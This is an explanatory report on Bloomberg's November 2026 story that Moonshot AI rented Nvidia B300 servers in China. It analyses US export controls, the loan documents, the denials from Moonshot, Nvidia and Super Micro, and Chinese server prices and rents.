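# Moonshot AI's reported contract to rent Nvidia B300 servers in China

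## Moonshot AI, Nvidia's B300 and the US export controls

On 10 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, had signed a contract in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. The United States requires companies to have a licence to sell these chips to China. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg relied on financing documents whose accuracy Moonshot disputes.

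### Moonshot and its Kimi models

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. The company's Chinese name means Dark Side of the Moon, after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Its investors include the technology groups Alibaba and Tencent and the venture capital firms IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 from backers such as Meituan, China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE.

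Moonshot's models are called Kimi. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download those numbers and run or adapt the model on their own hardware. Moonshot said at the release that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. Demand for K3 then strained Moonshot's computing capacity, and by September the company was discussing deals for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model and share the revenue, China Money Network reported. Such deals would let the American cloud companies serve Kimi's users with chips that Moonshot cannot buy.

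Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection of yearly sales from current subscriptions and contracts, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June. In July, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the company's valuation in a new funding round at over $30 billion. By October the valuation was about $50 billion, and Moonshot was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026). It had already filed confidentially for the listing, with a target of $3 billion, and had moved its legal home from an offshore jurisdiction to mainland China to satisfy regulators. Bloomberg's report about the B300 servers came out a few months before the planned share sale.

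### Why AI companies rent chips

Training and running a language model consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers, including the model's parameters. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch. A large training run can use thousands of chips for weeks. Because the chips all work on the same model, they must constantly exchange results, which makes the links between them nearly as important as the chips themselves.

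Inference means running the finished model for users. Each word of an answer takes another pass through the model, so the work grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. This work splits across separate machines more easily than training does, provided that each copy of the model has enough memory for its parameters. A company in Moonshot's position needs chips both to train its next model and to serve customers of its current one.

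Few developers own all the chips they use, because the hardware is expensive, loses value with each new generation, and needs a building with a great deal of power and cooling. Cloud companies buy it and rent it out. In its August results, Nvidia (2026) named five partners running racks of its newest generation: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius, all of which rent out computing. Investors can also steer a start-up towards a particular cloud. Rooprai, writing for Reuters in July 2026, relayed a Bloomberg report that Alibaba expects its portfolio companies to use its own cloud. Renting servers is therefore normal for a company like Moonshot, and the reported contract is unusual only because it involves B300 chips located in China.

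### From the chip to the cluster

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many calculations at once. A server is a single computer, and an AI server usually holds eight GPUs. Nvidia's page on the DGX B300, its own B300 server, lists eight GPUs with a total of 2.1 terabytes of memory. A rack is a cabinet of computing equipment, and a cluster is a group of servers or racks networked so they can share a job. At eight GPUs per server, the 32 servers in the reported contract would hold 256, a small cluster for a company that trains models of K3's size.

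The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to the newer Blackwell generation. *NVIDIA B300*, a reference page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the B300 as 50% faster than the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic and no faster in 8-bit arithmetic, with 49% more memory. B300 servers and GB300 racks use the same B300 chip, according to the hardware vendor OpenZeka. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a GB300 rack tightly enough that they can work as one unit, while a B300 server connects only eight this way. From least to most capable, the order is the H200, the B200, the B300 server and the GB300 rack.

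The difference in memory affects how many servers a large model needs. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes if its developer stores each parameter in 4 bits, a common way to compress models. A server with eight H200 chips has 1.1 terabytes of memory, according to a comparison by AceCloud, a cloud provider, so the model would have to be spread over two servers. It would fit in one B300 server, with memory left for users' conversations.

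When Moonshot reportedly signed the contract, the B300 was the best Nvidia chip in wide use, and its successor was just beginning to reach its first customers. Nvidia said on 26 August 2026 that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was ramping into full production, and it made its first commercial shipments of Rubin racks that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. One Rubin chip is about 2.6 times as fast as the B300 in 4-bit training arithmetic, according to preliminary figures on Nvidia's HGX platform page. News reports often call the B300 Nvidia's most powerful or most advanced chip, which was no longer quite right by August 2026.

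### How the US rules measure a chip

Export controls need a number that officials can compare with a limit. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP, which the US control list defines in a technical note to its entry on advanced chips, 3A090:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest resulting TPP counts.

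TPP is calculated from a chip's speed on ordinary, dense matrices, but many data sheets give the speed for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero. The chip can skip those entries and appear twice as fast. For the H200, a comparison table by the-dsvolk, a personal technical site, gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Using the sparse figure would give 31,664 and wrongly put the chip above the limit of 21,000 that BIS, the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, set in January 2026.

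The same calculation for the newer chips uses SemiAnalysis' figures for Blackwell and Nvidia's preliminary ones for Rubin:

| Chip | Generation | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Dense 4-bit speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | none | 15,832 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | Blackwell | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | Rubin | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 |

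By this measure, 256 B300 chips equal about 870 H200s. The ratio somewhat overstates the B300's advantage because it is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for inference than for most training. At 8 bits, the same 256 chips equal about 580 H200s.

### The controls from 2022 to summer 2026

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It argued that China was using advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own population. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, which kept them outside the rule. A year later BIS closed that gap by dropping link speed as a test and judging chips by TPP and by TPP per area of silicon. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 for China, and in April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for that too. Nvidia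 took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20 that quarter.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but did not settle what it would contain. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster nonetheless sees a clear long-term trend. It writes that successive rules have aimed to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power for frontier models, the most capable AI models, which have both military and civilian uses.

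The largest loosening of the controls came after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in 2025. Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS put the policy into law on 15 January 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register (2026), *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Until then, applications to export such chips to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refused them unless there was a strong reason not to. Officials now decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

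An applicant has to meet a list of conditions:

- American customers must not wait longer for their orders because of the sale, and the chip must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that no barred party gets at the chips over a network.
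- An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil before export.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but under the laboratory condition the chips must pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on them. By May 2026 it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. AsiaOne names Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among them, but not Moonshot.

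The rule does not name Blackwell, but the B300 exceeds both of its limits, with a TPP of 54,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. An application to export it to China therefore still faces a presumption of denial. The H200 is within both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so the presumption of denial still applies to an H200 that a company wants to send to China from a third country or transfer to another owner inside China.

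BIS justified its policy as a matter of competition with China, citing the need to maintain "technological superiority". Its conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed America's capabilities or supply. To preserve the US lead, the policy allows China a limited number of previous-generation chips, after American buyers have theirs, but no current-generation chips.

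### China's own limits on Nvidia chips

Chinese companies also need their government's consent. Beijing wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and in 2026 it withheld approval for most of the H200 chips that Washington was prepared to allow into China. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could receive permission to buy limited quantities for training, and that they should favour Chinese processors for inference. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. These details come from The Information, as cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most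 of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so for US purposes the chips were already in China and needed only Beijing's approval. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had come through intermediaries and indirect routes.

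On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She did not say why shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent. Her figure looks too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips, since it comes to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in other quarters, or many of the chips have not yet counted as sold, or the two unnamed people's figure for the stockpile is too high.

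### Three ways to use Nvidia chips

In late 2026, a Chinese company therefore needed permission from two governments to buy chips under licence. Both had reasons to refuse, and the most advanced chip it could buy this way was the H200. A company without its own licence could still rent from one that had bought chips lawfully. Some Hopper chips in China do not depend on the 2026 policy, because Nvidia sold the H800 and the H20 there while the rules allowed it.

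Renting offshore was the easier way to get access to Blackwell chips. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia or Europe, for example, and the Chinese customer sends in data and receives results. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, wrote on 6 November that American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese customers in this way. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.) Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which it dropped when BIS restricted remote access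 later in November.

That leaves hardware that is physically in China and came without a licence. Traders divert it from the country or customer named in the export papers, or buy it abroad and carry it in. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each. The user doesn't have to import or buy the servers, because a Chinese owner can install them and rent them out like any other cloud company.

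On paper, such a rental looks much like an ordinary one, so the chip's model and location are the main clues to whether it is lawful. A Hopper chip in Qingyang may well be there lawfully. According to Hess, a Chinese customer could lawfully rent a B300 in Indonesia until November 2026. A B300 in Qingyang would have needed a licence, which BIS refuses by default. Stan notes that Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained one.

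## What the financing documents say and what Moonshot denies

### The loan behind the servers

The documents that Bloomberg reviewed are two financing contracts signed on 4 August 2026, according to Bangkokbiznews' *กำแพงชิปสหรัฐ ‘มีรอยรั่ว’* (2026), a Thai business newspaper's account of the report. The contracts are between Lingmeixin (Beijing) Technology, which owns the servers, and Beijing Zhongguancun Bank, which financed the purchase. Moonshot is not a party to either contract. They mention its agreement to rent the servers because Lingmeixin offered that agreement to the bank as security. The evidence about Moonshot therefore comes from a borrower and its lender, and Bangkokbiznews mentions no copy of the rental contract itself.

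Stan reports that the documents describe the 32 servers as made by the American company Super Micro and located in Qingyang, one of China's national computing hubs. It also reports that Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan (about $30 million) from the bank to buy them, using the servers and its contract with Moonshot as collateral.

Lingmeixin, which owns the servers, describes itself on its website as a distributor of drones made by the Chinese company DJI. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including the spirit Maotai, and has recently moved into AI. The documents don't show where the drinks company got them. The servers entered China at some point between leaving Super Micro's factory and reaching the drinks company, and that step needed a US licence. Bloomberg could not confirm a licence, but this is weak evidence that none was granted, because US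 law keeps applications confidential and reporters normally learn of one only when the applicant or an official talks about it.

Accounts of Bloomberg's report disagree about what its largest sum, 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), refers to. Stan calls it the value of the rental, about $2 million per server, and cites Bloomberg's estimate that this is roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. Bangkokbiznews gives the same figures for the servers themselves, at 13.5 million yuan each. The headline in *#B300 新聞*, from the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, also uses "valuation" rather than rent.

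The 432 million yuan may be what the parties thought the servers were worth, in which case the rent is unknown. A price 350% above another is 4.5 times as high, so $2.03 million per server implies an American figure of about $450,000. That is close to the usual US retail price of a B300 server, about $400,000 according to a Financial Times report that cnyes summarises. Bloomberg's comparison therefore looks like one between purchase prices. Comparing rents would also require the length of the contract, which neither Stan nor Bangkokbiznews gives.

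Moonshot cannot have trained Kimi K3 on the servers it agreed to rent in August, because the model was already out by then. It could have used them to serve K3 to customers or to work on a later model.

### Three replies

Besides disputing the documents, Moonshot told Bloomberg that it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and that it neither took part in the financing nor approved it. The denial is firm but narrow, because Moonshot could have used the servers through another company without having any relationship with Lingmeixin. Neither account of the reply includes a denial that Moonshot has ever used B300 chips in China, or an explanation of how its name got into the loan papers. Moonshot also does not appear to have called the contract a forgery, which would be natural if it knew that somebody had invented it.

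Moonshot's denial of any part in the financing is consistent with the documents. A company that rents out equipment can borrow against the rent without involving its customer, so Moonshot could have rented the servers without knowing about the loan.

Nvidia said that the firms involved are not its customers and do not receive its support. Bangkokbiznews reported the reply as referring to the companies that bought the servers, and wrote that Nvidia also said it does not supply them with replacement products. Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers such as Super Micro, which build them into servers and sell the servers. A company that bought servers through resellers would therefore not be Nvidia's customer, even if every chip in them were genuine. The reply does not establish whether these chips are in Qingyang or who first bought them.

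Super Micro said that it does no business with the companies in question and follows US export rules. That may well be true even if they have its servers, because a server can change owners several times after the first sale. If Super Micro had the serial numbers, it could normally look up the first buyer of each machine. Neither account of its reply mentions such a search.

Lingmeixin, the drinks company and the bank know most about the deal, but Bangkokbiznews reports no reply from any of them. The bank would be the most useful source because it has a duty to check what it lends against and stands to lose money if the contract is not real.

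### How such records come about

A bank can check who owns a building in a land registry, but servers are harder to track because a borrower can move them, sell them or promise the same ones to two lenders. To address this, the credit reference centre of China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, runs a national online registry of claims on movable property. The registry covers mortgages on equipment, leases that finance a purchase, and pledges of money that customers owe. If two lenders have registered claims on the same server, the one who registered first generally gets paid first, so lenders have good reason to file quickly and to describe the equipment well enough to identify it.

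The lender usually makes the entry. Under a State Council decision that took effect in January 2021, the parties register their own claims and are responsible for the truth of what they file. The central bank's registry does not verify the contents, such as whether a server exists, which chips it contains or whether a customer has signed. An entry is therefore good evidence that a lender claims security over an asset, but much weaker evidence that the asset is as described.

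The bank is responsible for most of the checking, and can ask for invoices, inspect the equipment and telephone the customer. The customer matters a great deal for a loan like Lingmeixin's. At the American retail price of $400,000 each, 32 servers would be worth $12.8 million, less than half of the $30 million loan. The bank must have counted on higher Chinese prices for the hardware, on the income from the contract, or on both. A drone distributor has no obvious way to repay 200 million yuan from its ordinary business, whereas Moonshot was raising money that summer at a valuation of over $30 billion. A pledge of the contract lets the bank claim Moonshot's payments if Lingmeixin stops repaying.

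Chinese courts do not treat the registration of such a pledge as proof that the customer owes anything. Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation of the rules on security, a customer who has confirmed to the lender that a debt exists cannot later deny it. Without that confirmation, the lender has to prove the debt by other means. A careful bank would have asked Moonshot to confirm the contract in writing. If Moonshot is right that it did not approve the financing, the bank may have lent 200 million yuan without that written confirmation, which would have been its best protection.

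Using a false contract to get a loan is a form of loan fraud under Article 193 of China's Criminal Law. If the borrower meant to keep the money, the penalty for the largest sums ranges from ten years to life in prison. A borrower who intended to repay can still face prison under a separate article if the bank suffers a heavy loss. These penalties make a false entry unlikely in any one case, though Chinese banks do lose money to forged contracts and borrowed company seals.

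### The registry and the missing name

The central bank's registry probably held the Moonshot documents. cnyes writes of documents filed with regulators in Beijing, and Bangkokbiznews mentions an official database, but neither names the authority. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES lists the People's Bank of China among the keywords of *中關村銀行貸款文件揭露細節* (2026), its article on the loan papers, but this is weak evidence. A stronger reason is that the registry exists to record loans like this one, made against equipment and a customer contract. Reuters later found similar records there about other companies' AI servers.

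Bloomberg asked for comment on 3 November, according to Bangkokbiznews. When it published its report a week later, the database records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The timing suggests that someone with control over the entry heard about Bloomberg's question within days and changed the records because of it.

If the entry was in the central bank's registry, the lending bank probably deleted the wording, because the registry's rules have the lender file amendments. A company that objects to an entry can ask the lender to correct it and, if the lender refuses, can attach an objection, but it cannot rewrite the entry. Moonshot may have complained and got a mistake corrected. The bank or Lingmeixin may equally have wanted to shield a valuable customer from attention, or the contract may have ended earlier and the question reminded the bank to update its filing. The deletion fits all of these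 explanations, but the hurry shows that the original wording mattered to one of the parties.

Users search the registry by the name of the company that has given security, in this case Lingmeixin. A search for Moonshot's name would not normally bring up a loan in which it is only the customer, so Moonshot could have been named in the records for three months without noticing.

### Servers in Shanghai and Wuhu

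Two reports from later in November show how much records of this kind can reveal. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) draws on dozens of filings in what it describes as a central-bank credit registry. The filings concern companies tied to the family and associates of Alice Huang. She formerly owned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and is under US investigation. The filings list up to 764 servers and computing modules valued at $270 million, and another $31 million in networking equipment.

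Most of the servers belong to five leasing deals from May to December 2024. The customer was Century Litong, which rents out servers and is a preferred cloud partner of Nvidia. In such deals, a finance company pays for the equipment and the customer repays the company over time. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers worth $57 million. The five deals list up to 512 servers, valued in the filings at 1.42 billion yuan (about $200 million). Four of the deals place the equipment at one large data centre in Shanghai.

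The other 252 items are modules that a related company, Wuhu Century Longteng, pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan. The documents do not give the modules' location. The $270 million total is the $200 million plus this $70 million, so Reuters appears to have used the loan amount as the value of the modules. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) cautions that the listed values need not represent new spending or separate purchases. A company can finance the same server twice, which would explain why Reuters writes "up to".

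Reuters says the records do not establish whether the servers contained prohibited chips, or how and when they entered China. One entry gives a clue to the type of chip. It describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, and gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs", or 989 thousand trillion operations per second, which is about 966 trillion per chip. Nvidia's H100, H800 and H200 all reach about 989 trillion in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so whoever filled in the form probably had one of these chips in mind and either rounded the total or copied the figure for a single chip with the wrong unit. The H20 is much too slow to match this figure. But the entry does not distinguish the H800, which Nvidia sold lawfully in China until late 2023, from the H100 and H200, which needed a licence.

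Reuters also had confirmation from outside the registry that such financing took place. Century Litong's parent company, the manufacturer Lettall Electronic, had disclosed guarantees for its subsidiary's leasing contracts. Neither the registry documents nor these disclosures identify the users of the servers. Tencent owns about 10% of the company that developed the Shanghai data centre, but Reuters found nothing to establish that Tencent had bought, rented or operated these servers, and Tencent says it never had any commercial relationship with Megaspeed.

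Two days later, Bloomberg reported on hardware at the same data centre. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 rack to Shanghai Innovation Bank for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The November loan documents include the rack's serial number. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had first bought it.

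The serial number is stronger evidence than a description alone, because Shuoyao could hardly have made up one that matched a GB300 rack in a manufacturer's database. But the check cannot locate the rack, since the same number would appear on an invoice in Singapore and on a machine in Shanghai. Bloomberg still relied on the loan papers for the location. Its reporters could not establish how the rack reached China. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

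Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a server with GB200 chips, also of the Blackwell generation, at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. The lender was a leasing firm that belongs to a Shanghai government agency. At least two Chinese lenders besides Zhongguancun Bank were therefore willing to accept Blackwell hardware as security and to have it described as such in official filings. This makes the Qingyang loan look less strange, as does its size. Shuoyao borrowed about 1.3 million yuan for each of the 72 chips in its rack, while Lingmeixin borrowed about 0.8 million for each of its 256, assuming the usual eight per server. A chip in a GB300 rack is worth more than one in a B300 server, but nothing in these figures suggests that Lingmeixin's loan was inflated.

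Neither account of the Qingyang documents mentions serial numbers. If the loan papers contain them, the same kind of search could show whether Super Micro built these 32 servers. Neither that search nor the Shanghai records would help establish who rented them. Bloomberg's report of 10 November depends on a customer's name, which is the part of a loan file that outsiders find hardest to check.

### Four explanations

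The simplest explanation is that Moonshot signed a contract with Lingmeixin and used the servers. Moonshot had a motive, since demand for K3 was straining its capacity that summer. A bank accepted the contract as security, and Lingmeixin would have committed a crime by inventing it. The choice of an obscure supplier also fits, because large cloud companies have reputations and overseas business to protect and would be wary of unlicensed Blackwell chips. But Moonshot said it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin, which was false if the contract was real and still running in November. A false denial would be dangerous a few months before a share sale, although admitting to the contract would have been dangerous too.

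Moonshot may instead have dealt with an intermediary, such as a cloud company that rented the servers from Lingmeixin and passed the capacity on. Moonshot's reply would then be literally true, and Moonshot might not even have known who owned the hardware. The bank could have named Moonshot as the final user because that made the loan look safer. But according to Stan, Lingmeixin pledged its own contract with Moonshot as security for the loan, and that contract would not exist if Lingmeixin had dealt only with an intermediary. For this explanation to hold, either the loan papers must be loosely worded or all three companies must have signed a joint agreement, which would again contradict the denial. Neither Stan nor Bangkokbiznews names a possible intermediary.

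It is also possible that Lingmeixin, or somebody who dealt with it, showed the bank a contract that Moonshot knew nothing about. Moonshot's name was being misused at the time. Caijing's *月之暗面发布融资事宜严正声明* (2026) reproduces a statement of 29 June in which Moonshot warned of false financing and share deals in its name. Moonshot also disowned documents that supposedly carried its seal and guaranteed investors an allocation of shares. In China a company seal on a contract serves much the same purpose as a signature elsewhere, so people who could produce such documents could also have produced a rental contract. On 14 August, ten days after the date of the loan contracts, Moonshot said that it had gone to the police about false financing, according to TMTPost's *月之暗面声明*.

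Both warnings concern investors who wanted to buy Moonshot's shares, and neither mentions servers. They show that forgers had an interest in the company's name, but not that Lingmeixin was one of them. If the contract was forged, the bank either failed to make the most obvious check on a loan of 200 million yuan or was misled when it did. A forgery would also cast doubt on the rest of the file, since a borrower who invented a customer might also have invented servers.

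Finally, Moonshot may have signed a contract that nobody carried out. Lingmeixin needed the loan to buy the servers, so on 4 August it may not yet have had them and may only have planned to install them in Qingyang. Delivery could have failed, or Moonshot could have withdrawn once its lawyers looked at the origin of the chips. Moonshot could then have truthfully said in November, in the present tense, that it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin. Its search for computing capacity in Europe that autumn fits a failed delivery, but it fits a successful one almost as well, because 256 chips would have met only a little of the demand for K3. This explanation also doesn't account well for why Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy when it could simply have said that the deal had fallen through.

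If Moonshot had a direct contract that was still in force, it made a false statement, and if the contract was invented, someone committed fraud against the bank. If Moonshot used an intermediary or the contract was abandoned, careless paperwork or a carefully worded denial would be enough to explain the conflict, so both possibilities deserve more weight than they get in headlines about Moonshot renting the chips. Lingmeixin's bank statements would probably settle the matter. They would show regular payments from Moonshot if the contract was direct, payments from another company if there was an intermediary, a deposit at most if the contract was abandoned, and no payment from Moonshot if it was forged.

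## What the prices show

Other prices from 2026 help determine whether the 432 million yuan in the Moonshot documents is the rent for the 32 servers or their value. That is 13.5 million yuan per server, or about $253,000 per chip.

### The rent per hour

Cloud companies usually quote rent per chip-hour, the price of using one chip for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and a customer with a fixed contract normally pays for all of them, whether or not the chips are busy. If the 432 million yuan is rent, the hourly rate depends on the length of the contract, which is unknown:

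| Length of contract | Rent per server per month | Rent per chip-hour | US rate if this is 4.5 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,125,000 yuan | $28.90 | $6.42 |
| 3 years | 375,000 yuan | $9.63 | $2.14 |
| 5 years | 225,000 yuan | $5.78 | $1.28 |

The last column applies Bloomberg's estimate of the gap between the Chinese and American prices.

The closest American benchmark is for the B200, the next chip down. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) cites data from the price tracker Ornn showing that B200 rent peaked at $6.11 an hour on 30 May 2026 and then fell. The B300 has more memory and should cost somewhat more. Its contract rents did not fall from one month to the next until November, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by cnyes, so they were probably steady or rising in August.

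The one-year rate in the table is 4.7 times $6.11, the three-year rate is 1.6 times $6.11, and the five-year rate is slightly below it. If Bloomberg was comparing rents, only a contract of about one year fits its estimate. But comparing purchase prices happens to give the same ratio, because a year's rent for eight chips at $6.11 per chip-hour is about $428,000, close to what an American buyer pays for the whole server.

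Rents inside China make it unlikely that Moonshot's contract was for one year. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that the top rent on a one-year contract in April was 190,000 yuan a month. This must be the rent for a whole server, because if it were the rent for each chip, the owner would have earned back the cost of the server in less than five months. The rent was about $4.80 per chip-hour, less than the peak rent for a B200 in the United States a month later. Renting in China was thus no more expensive than renting in the United States, although buying a server there cost nearly twice as much. Chinese customers could also rent chips abroad, which probably kept local owners from charging more.

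A one-year contract at 13.5 million yuan per server would have cost Moonshot six times April's highest rent, while the price of the servers themselves less than doubled between April and early August. The contract would also have taken more than a fifth of Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, for 256 chips of a kind it could still rent lawfully in other countries.

Three to five years is more plausible. If rents rose in proportion to server prices, the top rent in August was about 325,000 yuan a month, and 13.5 million yuan would pay for three and a half years. If rents stayed at April's level, the same sum would pay for almost six years. In either case, Moonshot would have paid much less than 4.5 times the American rent, and Bloomberg's 350% figure would refer to the price of the hardware.

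### The price of a server in China

In late 2025 a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States. By the end of April the Chinese price was about 7 million yuan and the US price was $550,000, according to Pan and colleagues. Their four unnamed industry sources attributed the rise partly to a crackdown on smuggling, particularly the US prosecution in March of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. Uncertainty about H200 exports also contributed to the rise.

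Demand was also growing quickly. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models handled 32% of the world's tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) in March 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. The price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a smaller workstation card popular with AI start-ups, also rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

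In June, Chinese chip traders told the Financial Times that the price of a B300 server had risen from 4 million to over 8 million yuan in six months, cnyes reported. On 3 August, the day before the date on Lingmeixin's loan contracts, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported in *B300半年涨三倍* (2026) that the price was above 12 million yuan and that sellers now changed their prices daily instead of weekly. The business magazine Caijing gives figures for April, September and October in *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of the trade in Shenzhen, which borders Hong Kong.

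In Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November. The headline calls the product a rack, but the price fits an eight-chip server. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), also in Tom's Hardware, reports offers of up to $3.4 million on 26 November, a week after the new US rule on remote access.

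| Date | Price quoted in China | In dollars | Multiple of a US price of $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | $0.8 to 1.0 million | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| June | over 8 million yuan | $1.2 million | 2.1 |
| 3 August | over 12 million yuan | $1.8 million | 3.3 |
| September | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.1 |
| 10 October | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 4.6 |
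| 9 November | about 19 million yuan | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| 26 November | up to 23 million yuan | $3.4 million | 6.2 |

The American price of a B300 server is uncertain. Caijing and Reuters both give about $550,000, while the Financial Times gives $400,000, perhaps for a server with less memory or networking equipment. The 13.5 million yuan in the Moonshot documents is 3.7 times the higher price and five times the lower one. Bloomberg's figure of 4.5 times is between the two.

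The August to October prices in the table are for servers that sellers said they had in stock. Buyers willing to wait paid less. An employee of a chip services company told Caijing that in early August a server for delivery to Shenzhen in eight to twelve weeks cost $1.35 million, or about 9.06 million yuan. By 8 September the price was 10.3 million yuan.

### Whether the loan, the rent and the price fit together

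The figure in the documents, 13.5 million yuan per server, lies between the prices for servers in stock in early August and in September, so it is a believable value for the hardware on 4 August. It is also a believable total rent, because an owner who had to pay about 12 million yuan for a server would want to earn at least that much from it over a contract of several years. Stan and Bangkokbiznews disagree about what the sum refers to, but this matters less than it first appears because the two amounts would be close in this market.

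Lingmeixin's loan of 200 million yuan comes to 6.25 million yuan per server, a little less than half of 13.5 million. A bank has good reason to lend only half the value of these servers, because their price could fall quickly if Washington or Beijing changed its policy, and the bank might have trouble selling hardware that the United States bars from China. If the 432 million yuan is rent, Moonshot's payments would also cover the loan more than twice over.

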